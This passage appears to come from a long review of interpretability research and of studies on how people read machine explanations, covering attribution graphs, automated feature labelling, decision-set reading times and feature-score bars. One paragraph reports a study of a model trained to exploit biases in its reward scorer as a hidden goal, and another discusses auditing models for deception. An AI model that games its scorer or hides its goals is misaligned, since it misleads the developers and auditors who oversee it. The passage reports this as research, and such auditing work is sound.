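The researchers then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What researchers remove so that they can read the graph

The Dallas diagram is easy to follow because most of the graph has been removed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm first prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues published several versions of one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, to show what pruning loses. The completeness score measures the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features account for.

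| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes", which become the boxes in the published diagrams. In one prompt, the model has to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. For the acronym, it only matters that the word starts with D, so researchers put all three features in one box.

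Ameisen and colleagues justify these steps by the reader's needs. They call it a fundamental challenge to find abstractions and interfaces "that manage the cognitive load of understanding complex computations". A supernode is a chunk in George Miller's sense, since it lets a researcher handle several features as one item. Sparsity reduces the number of items that interact. The team also built an interactive display that lets researchers return to nodes they have examined, so they have less to remember. Experts evidently need this help as much as anyone, although their chunks are different. For example, the box labelled "say a capital" is only useful to someone who knows what it means for a feature to promote an output.

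Grouping leaves out details, and which details it leaves out depends on the claim the researcher wants to illustrate. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as highly simplified and partly subjective. They roughly estimate that they obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

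Some failures come from the method, which takes the model's attention patterns as given. The graphs therefore cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, when the model is asked which year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

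The stand-in may also be a poor guide to the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same in stand-ins for five small language models. They measured overlap as the share of features on either sentence's list that appeared on both. Depending on the model and the type of stand-in, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 after they replaced one word with a synonym, and between 0.13 and 0.54 after a full paraphrase. After one rewording, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activated features for workplace culture. Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the original models, because one of those models changed its prediction for 21 percent of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff did not test the type of stand-in that Anthropic used for Haiku,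 but researchers should be cautious about applying a graph of one wording to another.

Cynthia Rudin's objection to simple stand-ins for credit models applies here too. The diagram of a weight-sparse model describes the network that produces the answer, but that network is weak for the compute it uses. An attribution graph describes a model that people use, but it relies on an approximation whose limits are hard to see.

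### Descriptions that one model writes and another scores

Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In the usual method, one model reads passages marked to show where a feature was active and proposes a description, such as "places in Texas". A second model, the simulator, receives the description and the unmarked passages and predicts how active the feature was on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

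*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to groups of neurons and compared machine descriptions with human ones for eight groups in a circuit like the Dallas one. Both predicted about equally well which input words drove a group, with average correlations of 0.77 for the machine descriptions and 0.78 for the human ones. The machine descriptions were better at predicting each group's effect on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65.

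Language models can also group features into supernodes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do this for graphs of a small open model. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, while the same work can take a person one to two hours. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini found the group for the intermediate state or country. Patel and colleagues also used this method to choose graphs for a person to review. They annotated 1,000 graphs, had a model pick 10, and found two interesting ones. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active before the model being studied had written anything about water. It then named a fork of the Flathead River.

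The simulator's test resembles forward simulation with a language model in place of the volunteer, which limits what the score can show. A simulator can apply a long description with a dozen exceptions to every word of a passage, where a person would lose track, and the correlation does not penalize length. The score also covers only one feature or group at a time, but the reader of a graph has to understand the interactions among many of them.

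A description can predict a feature's activity well and still be wrong about what the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed the places where it was active in example texts. When they plotted its activity over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it detected one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. On texts where such sums are common, the mistaken description could still score well. Patel and colleagues likewise found their automatic labels too coarse for arithmetic.

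The mistake about sums was human, so human labels are not a safe standard either. A better way to compare the labels would be to give researchers the same graph with each set and ask them to predict what happens when someone suppresses a feature.

### Judging a circuit by the decisions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by what people can do with it. They call research actionable if its findings guide decisions with a purpose beyond interpretability, such as fixing a model or choosing whether to trust it. They say researchers should name the audience, propose a specific action and test whether it works better than simple alternatives. For changing a model's behaviour, these include rewriting the prompt and training the model further, which often did better than interpretability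 methods in a benchmark they cite. Their table shows how much the requirements differ between audiences.

| Audience | Example of an action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data, or remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, and methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy AI | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
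| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning, or refine a workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A broad rationale in human terms, and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The quote circuit is useful only to researchers, and no developer needs it to fix anything. Orgad and colleagues argue that even a developer needs something more specific than a finding that two layers interact. End users may find it more practical to question the model in conversation than to inspect its internals.

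Attribution graphs have come closer to informing a decision. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. An auditor could use such a finding to hold back a release. But the researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, and an auditor would usually have to discover it.

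The main reply is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues attribute this argument to David Bau and accept it, asking only that the field keep track of practical results. In an example they give to support it, a 2021 study described MLP layers as a kind of memory that stores facts under keys. The study recommended no action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing what a model has learned. Hu and colleagues go further and regard finding out how a network computes as a scientific discovery, regardless of its practical use.

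Complete accounts could also help verify that a mechanism is absent. A partial graph can show that a mechanism exists, which may be enough for a developer who wants to remove it. But an auditor may need to establish that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, and a graph with error nodes and pruned features cannot rule one out. Orgad and colleagues consider this kind of verification largely unsolved. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The resulting circuits would probably have far more than 12 nodes, and Gao and colleagues expect that researchers may need automated help to read them.

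## How the complexity of a set of rules slows its readers

Gao and colleagues judged their circuits by counting edges, but did not check whether people find a circuit with fewer edges easier to follow. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran that kind of check for written rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They added lines, new concepts and repeated terms to sets of rules and timed people using the rules.

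### Decision sets, and why the readers fed aliens

A decision set is a collection of if-then rules that apply independently of one another, so a reader can take them in any order. The bank's two rules for refusing a loan, with approval for everyone else, are a small decision set. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) contrasts decision sets with decision lists, in which an "else" joins each rule to the next. The third rule in a decision list applies only if the first two do not, so the reader has to keep those in mind too.

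Lakkaraju and colleagues gave 47 students either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records, and asked them to describe the patients who have a given disease. The descriptions were right 81 percent of the time with the set and 17 percent with the list. A right answer took just under two minutes with the set and more than six and a half minutes with the list. Different algorithms produced the two models, so the rules themselves also differed, and the "else" that joins the list's rules may not explain the whole gap.

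Lage and colleagues used only decision sets and varied their complexity. Participants chose meals or medicines for fictional aliens, so that they could not answer from what they already knew about ordinary ones. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants could not reuse what they had learned from the last one. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, dairy and so on. The medical version used the same logic with invented drugs in place of foods, and the researchers meant it to feel riskier.

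The following rules are invented but have the same form. The alien is humming, and it is the weekend.

- If the alien is coughing or humming, it is gloomy.
- If it is gloomy and it is the weekend, it wants fruit and grains.
- If it is gloomy and it is raining, it wants fruit and dairy.
- If it is laughing and it is raining, it wants vegetables.

Participants answered three types of question. In simulation, they predicted the system's recommendation, such as which kinds of food the alien wants. In verification, they checked a suggested answer, such as whether apples and milk would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether that verdict would change if, for example, it were raining instead of the weekend.

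Humming makes the alien gloomy, and a gloomy alien wants fruit and grains at the weekend. Apples and milk do not satisfy it, because milk is not a grain. If it were raining, the third rule would apply instead, and apples and milk would satisfy the alien. This counterfactual question, which asks whether a given change would alter the verdict, is easier than the one Doshi-Velez and Kim described, in which people have to find the change themselves. Lage and colleagues compare the easier question to checking a model for discrimination by asking whether the prediction would have been the same for a person of another race or gender.

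### Six seconds for a concept, one for a line

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. The experiments tested three kinds of complexity, each with both meals and medicines. The researchers analyzed answers only from the 367 people who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes over an answer. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

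| Change to the rules | Levels tested | Meals (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2, 5 or 10 | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more new concept | 1, 3 or 5 | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| Concepts written out inside the rules, not named separately | written out or named | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition of a term | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

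An asterisk marks the effects that remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. The paper's text says the significant effects of lines and terms were for meals, but the p-values in its table indicate they were for medicines. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, like "gloomy" in the example. Lage and colleagues expected repetition to slow people down, because a reader has to look at every line where a relevant word appears, but they found no significant effect.

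None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers think their instructions led people to slow down rather than make mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, adds that accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with a time limit. A loan officer with forty files to clear might therefore make mistakes where these participants only slowed down.

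The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were roughly a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions, and correct answers took 14 to 21 seconds longer. One likely reason is that people had to work through the rules twice, once for the original alien and once for the changed one.

Concepts and lines are not quite comparable. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that readers had to work through every concept to reach the answer, whereas a reader can skip a line that clearly does not apply. Readers must also hold the result of each concept in working memory as they move on. An extra concept therefore adds a step of reasoning, while an extra line may need little more than a glance. A line that the reader had to apply might well add more than one second.

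An earlier study by most of the same team suggests that the exact figures are unstable. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people, kept 452 and tested only verification. Each added line slowed people by 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and each added concept by 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Concepts again slowed people more than lines did, but at most about twice as much, rather than five or six times as much. Each repetition added slightly more than two seconds, a significant effect for meals but not for medicines. With medicines, accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly as concepts were added, perhaps because the harder questions made people concentrate.

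### Why naming a concept made people slower

Participants in both studies answered faster when the rules spelled out a phrase such as "coughing or humming" each time than when the rules defined it once as "gloomy" and used that name. They were 12 to 15 seconds faster in 2018 and 8 to 13 seconds faster in 2019, even though spelling out the phrase made the rules longer and more repetitive. Names had been expected to help in both studies.

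Part of the difference may come from the extra lines, since each definition adds one. The experiments used an average of three concepts, whose definitions would account for only about three of the 8 to 13 seconds at the 2019 rate of about a second per line. At the 2018 rate, they would account for 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer to settle the answer in one long line rather than in two short ones. Someone who meets "gloomy" in a rule has to find the definition, work out whether it holds, remember the result and find the rule again.

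Participants also had little chance to benefit from the names. Each name appeared in only two rules and was of no further use once the next alien arrived, so participants could not get the long practice that Sidney Smith had with his names for groups of digits. Familiar names may work better. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people could recognize sometimes made simulation faster, and they recommend testing whether names still slow people down when the concept is familiar or recurs more often.

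Until someone runs that test, the bank would do better to write "a credit history of under three years" in its letter to the applicant than to define "thin file" and refer back to it. It can use the term with loan officers, because they already know it.

### How far the timings apply to other readers

Lage and colleagues excluded 59 percent of the people they recruited, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The remaining participants could already handle logical rules, and most had a university degree. Many of the bank's customers are like the people who were excluded, and complex rules might slow them more than they slowed the participants, or lead them to give up. The participants were not experts either, although the researchers designed the task with experts in mind.

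Participants earned $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average, so anyone who finished faster earned more per hour. This gave them a reason to hurry despite the instructions. Their ratings of difficulty closely followed their response times, and they may have disliked the rules with many concepts partly because those rules reduced their hourly pay.

The team also wrote the rules by hand, with one decision set for each combination of levels, and reused each set for all three tasks with the words shuffled. If the set with five concepts was harder to read for some other reason, the delay would have looked like an effect of the number of concepts. Rules learned from real data contain numerical thresholds, such as debt above 40 percent of income, which require arithmetic that the alien rules did not.

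No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest study, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw a decision tree, a set of weights like the coefficients of a linear regression, or a mixture of both. They were again less accurate on counterfactual tasks than on forward simulation, though here the counterfactual tasks required them to find the change themselves. The mushroom tree was more complex than the wine tree, but the data also differed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of an additional rule.

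When Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed the explanation and people had to rely on memory, those who had learned rules became significantly less accurate at forward simulation. Those who had learned weights did not show the same drop. The alien experiments could not detect such a drop because their rules stayed on the screen. A loan officer who learns the bank's rules in training and then works without them also has to rely on memory.

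Studies of other kinds of explanation also find that people take longer when explanations are more complex. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested support for clinical decisions, people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. Explanations can also reduce effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated the mental demand of an optimization task out of 100. The average fell from 64 in a baseline phase to 59 with rule explanations, although practice could account for some of the change.

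### Turning seconds into a training penalty

An algorithm that learns rules from data can usually reduce its errors by adding more rules. Designers therefore add a penalty for complexity, called a regularizer, to the quantity the algorithm minimizes. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a weighted objective with seven terms, which covered accuracy and the number, length and overlap of the rules. When they removed the terms for number and length, the model's score rose from 61.2 to 63.6 on a measure where guessing earns 50, but the average rule grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. Whether the higher score justifies the longer rules depends on the weights, and Lage and colleagues propose using experiments with readers to guide the choice of weights.

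Suppose the bank's engineers have two decision sets that imitate its network. Set A has 10 lines and 1 new concept and disagrees with the network on 7 of every 100 applications. Set B has 5 lines and 3 concepts and disagrees on 6. If the engineers penalize only length, they will choose B, which is both shorter and more accurate. Suppose instead that they penalize estimated reading time and decide that saving five seconds is worth one additional disagreement per 100. They then minimize:

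disagreements per 100 + 0.2 × estimated seconds

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds at the 2019 rates (1 per line, 6 per concept) | 10 + 6 = 16 | 5 + 18 = 23 |
| Total to minimize | 7 + 3.2 = 10.2 | 6 + 4.6 = 10.6 |
| Seconds at the 2018 rates (3.5 per line, 6.5 per concept) | 35 + 6.5 = 41.5 | 17.5 + 19.5 = 37 |
| Total to minimize | 7 + 8.3 = 15.3 | 6 + 7.4 = 13.4 |

A scores better than B with the 2019 rates but worse with the 2018 rates. The calculation also assumes that the extra reading time from lines and from concepts can be added together, although the team tested them in separate experiments. An engineer would therefore need to time the bank's own readers before relying on the penalty. The factor of 0.2 expresses how much accuracy the bank is willing to give up to save a reader's time, so no experiment can supply it.

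Lage and colleagues also treat overlap between rules as equivalent to repeated terms, and conclude that designers have paid too much attention to it. But Lakkaraju and colleagues count an overlap whenever two rules apply to the same case, which can happen even if the rules share no words. For example, a rule about high debt and a short history may apply to the same applicant as a rule about three missed payments. If the two rules gave opposite answers, the reader would need a further rule to break the tie. The alien experiments did not test how hard that is, so they give designers little reason to stop penalizing overlap. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) still aimed for rules that overlap little, while *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) minimized the total number of terms.

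Another option is to measure readers directly during model selection instead of using the formula. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) first collected many models that were accurate enough, then timed people as they worked out the predictions of a few of them. They used a statistical model to estimate the times for the rest and to choose which model to test next. Their computer simulations showed that the best model by one measure of simplicity, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, could rank poorly by another. The human results also tended to favour different measures on different data sets, which is a reason to doubt that any single penalty would suit every task.

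### When a fuller explanation teaches more

The alien experiments measured how quickly people could apply rules in front of them, but not what they understood about a system afterwards. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied that understanding in 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant listened to up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had picked each song.

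The study distinguished soundness from completeness, since simple explanations often reduce both. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed some of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations included a flowchart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete had no flowchart and showed only five listeners.

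In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest mental-model scores, and most of those who received a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to work best. Readers of the sound but incomplete version also did badly. They pored over the tree diagrams, perhaps at the expense of everything else. Readers of the complete but unsound version learned a fair amount and considered the effort worthwhile, but three of them gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One of these readers, repeatedly told that loudness was the reason, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

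Each version had only four or five participants, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The score was based on correct statements minus incorrect ones, so some participants may have scored higher partly because they had been told more. Participants also spent up to two hours with a playlist made for them, and few people would spend that long on a letter from a bank.

The two lines of research are compatible because they concern different ways of making an explanation longer or shorter. Every alien decision set described its whole imaginary system, so those experiments compared easier and harder ways of presenting a complete account, whereas Kulesza and colleagues left parts of the system out. The bank can replace a defined term with plain words without depriving the applicant of any information. But if it omits the rule about missed payments to give her less to read, she may believe that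 only debt and credit history matter.

A full account can also be easier to manage when readers can open the details step by step. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of a model's training data. People who could open the details in steps took in more content than those with summaries, but reported a similar cognitive load. Those who received all the details at once did not consistently produce better critiques than readers of the summaries. Participants still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have given them less information.

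## How readers use bars of feature scores

The alien experiments timed people as they applied rules but did not record their reasoning. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with feature scores drawn as bars. They listened to people thinking aloud, built a model of memory and judgement from what they heard, and compared the model with the answers of 335 other people.

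### Signed and unsigned bars

In the wine version of the forward simulation task, participants saw five attributes (alcohol, sulphates, pH, sulphur dioxide and "vinegar taint"), each with a value and a meter showing whether that value was high or low. They had to say whether an AI system had classified the wine as Type 1 or Type 2. The researchers used these neutral names to avoid swaying participants with words like "low quality". Two other versions used data on people's incomes and on forest land.

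Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw SHAP or LIME scores for the case in front of them, drawn as bars without numbers. Signed bars were red or blue and pointed towards one type or the other. Unsigned bars showed only the scores that supported the AI's output, with any score against it set to zero, and did not reveal what that output was. For the invented loan refusal, unsigned bars would leave income and the steady job blank, and would not show whether the debt had helped or hurt the application.

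### What people did with the bars

Twenty undergraduates thought aloud while working through two sessions of ten cases. For each case, they made a prediction without bars, made another with bars if the session included them, and then learned the AI's output.

Without bars, readers settled on a few attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest, although there were only five in total. With signed bars, everyone added up the two sides. They looked mainly at the longest bars and turned to the short ones when the sides were nearly equal. One reader explained "choosing Label 1 because Alcohol has a very large red bar".

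Participants used unsigned bars in different ways. Some found the longest bars, recalled earlier wines with similar values for those attributes, and gave the same answer again. Others tried to do the sum anyway, using earlier cases to work out which way each attribute pushed the output. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as a rule that the wine is Type 1 if vinegar taint has a longer bar than alcohol. Such a rule treats a score as a property of the wine, but alcohol can have a long bar because the wine is strong or because it is weak, and high and low alcohol may push the output in opposite directions. Some participants became confused and went back to ignoring the bars.

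The main study recruited 335 people online, after a screening test on reading the display had excluded another 165. Each person saw one data set and one kind of display. Each of the two sessions had 10 practice cases with feedback, followed by 18 test cases with bars and 18 without. People could not have explained their reasoning on every case, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred it by simulating each strategy and picking the one that best matched a person's answers. The table gives the range across the three data sets when any bars were shown.

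| Strategy | No bars | Unsigned bars | Signed bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the same few attributes every time | all | 22–35% | none |
| Match the attributes with the longest bars to remembered cases | none | 18–37% | none |
| Add up signed scores, supplying the signs if necessary | none | 37–39% | all |
| Treat the scores as values | none | 3–7% | none |

The think-aloud study had found only one strategy for signed bars and one for no bars, so unsurprisingly everyone in those columns matched it. In the unsigned column, which is more informative, between a fifth and a third of people apparently ignored the bars. When the researchers hid the signed bars, only 32 to 65 percent of those who had trained with them kept adding up scores from memory, and the rest used a few fixed attributes instead. Random guessing best matched 14.2 percent of participants, whom the researchers excluded when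 comparing how well the strategies worked.

Among people who saw unsigned bars, those who matched the adding strategy predicted the AI significantly better than those who matched the fixed-attribute strategy, in all three data sets. This does not show that teaching people to add would help them, because nobody assigned the strategies and the adders may have been more able or more careful. The researchers also inferred each person's strategy from the same answers they used to measure accuracy. Someone who gets most cases right will tend to match whichever strategy gets most cases right, however they reasoned.

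### An accurate prediction with little understanding

The effect of the displays is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned them at random. The table shows the percentage of the AI's outputs that people predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Display | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars in view | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Unsigned bars in view | 80 | 62 | 65 |
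| Signed bars in practice, now hidden | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Unsigned bars in practice, now hidden | 74 | 59 | 69 |
| No bars at any time | 68 | 58 | 61 |

People did best when they could see signed bars. The scores in those bars add up to the output, or close to it, so a person can estimate the output by adding them, without knowing anything about how the AI judges wine. On the forest data, people were right 95 percent of the time while they could see the bars. People who had trained with the same bars but could no longer see them were right 57 percent of the time, no better than people who had never seen any.

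The tests with hidden bars come closer to measuring what people had learned. The paper's text reports that practicing with either kind of bar made people significantly better at predicting without them, but its tables show a significant difference in only one of the six comparisons, for unsigned bars on the wine data. The study may have been too small to detect differences in the other five, because the researchers assigned most participants to displays with bars, leaving roughly 16 people per data set who never saw any. The gap on the income data, 80 percent against 68, could well be a real benefit.

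This does little to help the bank's applicant, because her letter already tells her the output. To check the decision by adding signed bars, she would also need the baseline and the threshold. The bank's network starts from 0.70 and approves at 0.60, so an applicant whose scores add up to −0.05 gets the loan, even though the scores count against her overall.

Signed bars seem to prevent confusion. In the think-aloud study, everyone who saw them used them in the same sensible way, while people who saw unsigned bars used several strategies, at least one of them mistaken. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that heatmaps that discard negative scores may be harder to interpret for the same reason, but they did not test any heatmaps.

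### The memory model, with numbers

The CoAX model rests on instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. Each remembered case has an activation, A, which falls as time passes:

A = −λ ln(Δt), with λ = 0.5

Here Δt is the time since the person stored the case, and the researchers took the value of λ from earlier work on memory. The model ignores any case whose activation has dropped below a retrieval threshold, ρ. Every other case gets a vote for its own type, with a weight that depends on how recent it is and how closely it resembles the new one:

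weight = e^(−α × distance + A)

When α is large, only close matches count. With λ at 0.5, a case four times as old as another gets half the weight, other things being equal.

Suppose someone sees a wine with long unsigned bars for alcohol and sulphates, and tries to recall wines with similar values of both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new wine has 0.8 for alcohol and 0.6 for sulphates. Its distance from a remembered wine is the average of the two squared differences. If the remembered wine has 0.7 and 0.5, the distance is (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01. In this invented example, α is 28 and ρ is −2.6, close to the averages fitted to people who used this strategy. Time is in seconds.

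| Remembered wine | Alcohol, sulphates | Age | Distance | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | 0.7, 0.5 | 25 | 0.010 | −1.61 | 0.151 |
| Type 1 | 0.5, 0.4 | 16 | 0.065 | −1.39 | 0.041 |
| Type 2 | 0.8, 0.4 | 100 | 0.020 | −2.30 | 0.057 |
| Type 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 225 | 0 | −2.71 | forgotten |

The votes for Type 2 add up to 0.208 out of 0.249, so under the model this person has an 84 percent chance of answering Type 2. The forgotten wine was identical to the new one. If the threshold had been slightly lower, the person would have remembered that wine with a weight of 0.067, and the chance of answering Type 2 would have fallen to 66 percent.

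The fixed-attribute strategy uses the same memory, but compares cases only on the attributes that have best separated the two types so far. A reader who mistakes scores for values compares the bars instead of the wine's properties. To simulate a reader who adds the scores, the model multiplies the sum of the signed scores by a sensitivity parameter and converts the result into a probability. At the average fitted sensitivity of 2.8, a sum of 0.5 towards Type 2 gives an 80 percent chance of answering Type 2, while a sum of 0.1 gives only 57 percent. If the bars are unsigned, the model first recalls similar values of each attribute to decide which type the attribute supports.

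### How well the model fits people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. They trained each of the three on the same ten practice cases a participant had seen, then tuned it to that participant's answers. They report two measures, and lower is better on both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the participant's answers were according to the model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) starts from the same quantity and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, because extra parameters make it easier for a model to fit any set of answers.

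| Display | Measure | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | NLL | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| | BIC | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Unsigned bars | NLL | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| | BIC | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Signed bars | NLL | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| | BIC | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the best NLL throughout. With signed bars, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method have clearly better BICs than CoAX, although the paper prints CoAX's 25.7 in bold as the best. The 25.7 may be a mistake. The other models' BICs follow from their NLLs if each model has two adjustable parameters and each session has 18 answers. CoAX's adding strategy has three adjustable parameters, so the same formula gives it a BIC of about 19.8, which would be the best of the four. A BIC of 25.7 would require about five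 parameters.

Even with a corrected BIC, the evidence would be incomplete, because the researchers fitted CoAX to the same answers they used to judge it. They did not test whether CoAX, fitted to some of a person's answers, could predict the rest. They also compared the average scores of simulated participants with those of real people, and the two correlated at 0.988. But a correlation can be high even if one set of scores is consistently lower, and on the income data the simulated participants scored 3 to 8 percentage points below the real ones with every display.

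When given signed bars, all three ordinary models predicted the AI less accurately than people did, perhaps because ten examples were too few for them to learn that the bars should be added together. People grasp this quickly, and CoAX has this rule built in.

### Results from simulated readers only

After fitting the model, Bin Rawshan and colleagues used it to run experiments that would have been expensive with people. They simulated 100 participants per condition, varying the number of practice cases from 1 to 13 and the number of attributes from 1 to 9. As the number of attributes increased, accuracy fell with no bars in view, fell less with unsigned bars, and rose with signed bars. More practice helped up to a point when the bars were hidden, but made no difference when signed bars were in view, as expected if signed bars can be read without knowing the AI.

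No real person in the study saw nine attributes. The simulated participants kept the strategies and parameters of people who had seen five, so the model could not show whether real readers would change their approach or give up. The rise in accuracy with signed bars is the most doubtful result, since it implies that a longer list of scores is easier to use. The researchers present these results as hypotheses for others to test.

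### Fewer curves, or rules instead of scores

Designers can change the chart if they worry that a list of bars is too long. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) aims to lower the cognitive load of a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for every input. Its method smooths some curves, replaces others with a single marker for a straight-line effect, and drops the inputs that matter least. It produces many versions of the model, so designers can choose a balance of accuracy and load.

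The researchers estimated load by counting visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, one for each stretch between turning points. They then timed 305 people studying and memorizing different mixtures of charts. In the fitted model, a straight line in its own chart added about 1.8 times as much to the logarithm of reading time as one stretch of a curve did, and a marker added about 1.2 times as much. People seem to take in several stretches of a curve together, so counting stretches overstates the load of a curve with many turns.

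In simulations on four data sets, some versions were about as accurate as the full set of curves, and their estimated load was about as low as that of a short list of straight-line effects. On other data, reducing the load also reduced accuracy. Abdul and colleagues chose a favourable version for house prices and compared it with the full curves and the straight-line list in a test with 398 people. Each participant studied one of the three, redrew parts of it from memory, and then looked at the chart again to calculate how a change in one input would alter the price.

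People read the mixed chart faster than the full curves and remembered it better, and it matched the straight-line list in both respects. But the full curves were best for calculating changes, such as how much the bank applicant's result would improve if she repaid some debt. The mixed chart came second and the straight-line list last. Some participants disliked having to multiply. Only about a fifth of those who attempted the study had passed its chart-reading test, so many customers might struggle with all three formats.

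*Incremental XAI* (2024), which shares a co-author, Lim, with COGAM and CoAX, raises a different objection. Methods like COGAM reduce the mental effort each explanation takes on its own, but people accumulate knowledge from one explanation to the next. CoAX at least represents that accumulation.

A designer could also use rules instead of scores. In *Rules or Weights?*, the study of wines and mushrooms, Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared a decision tree with a fixed set of weights. The weights were the same for every case, unlike the bars in CoAX, which changed from one wine to the next. Neither format was better overall. With the explanation in view, people correctly predicted the AI's verdict on mushrooms 78.7 percent of the time with rules and 65.6 percent with weights. On wine, with the explanation hidden, those who had learned weights scored 72.3 percent, compared with 63.9 percent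 for rules. When they had to change one attribute of a wine to reverse the AI's output, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. Rules may have done better on mushrooms because that data had more relationships that a straight line describes badly.

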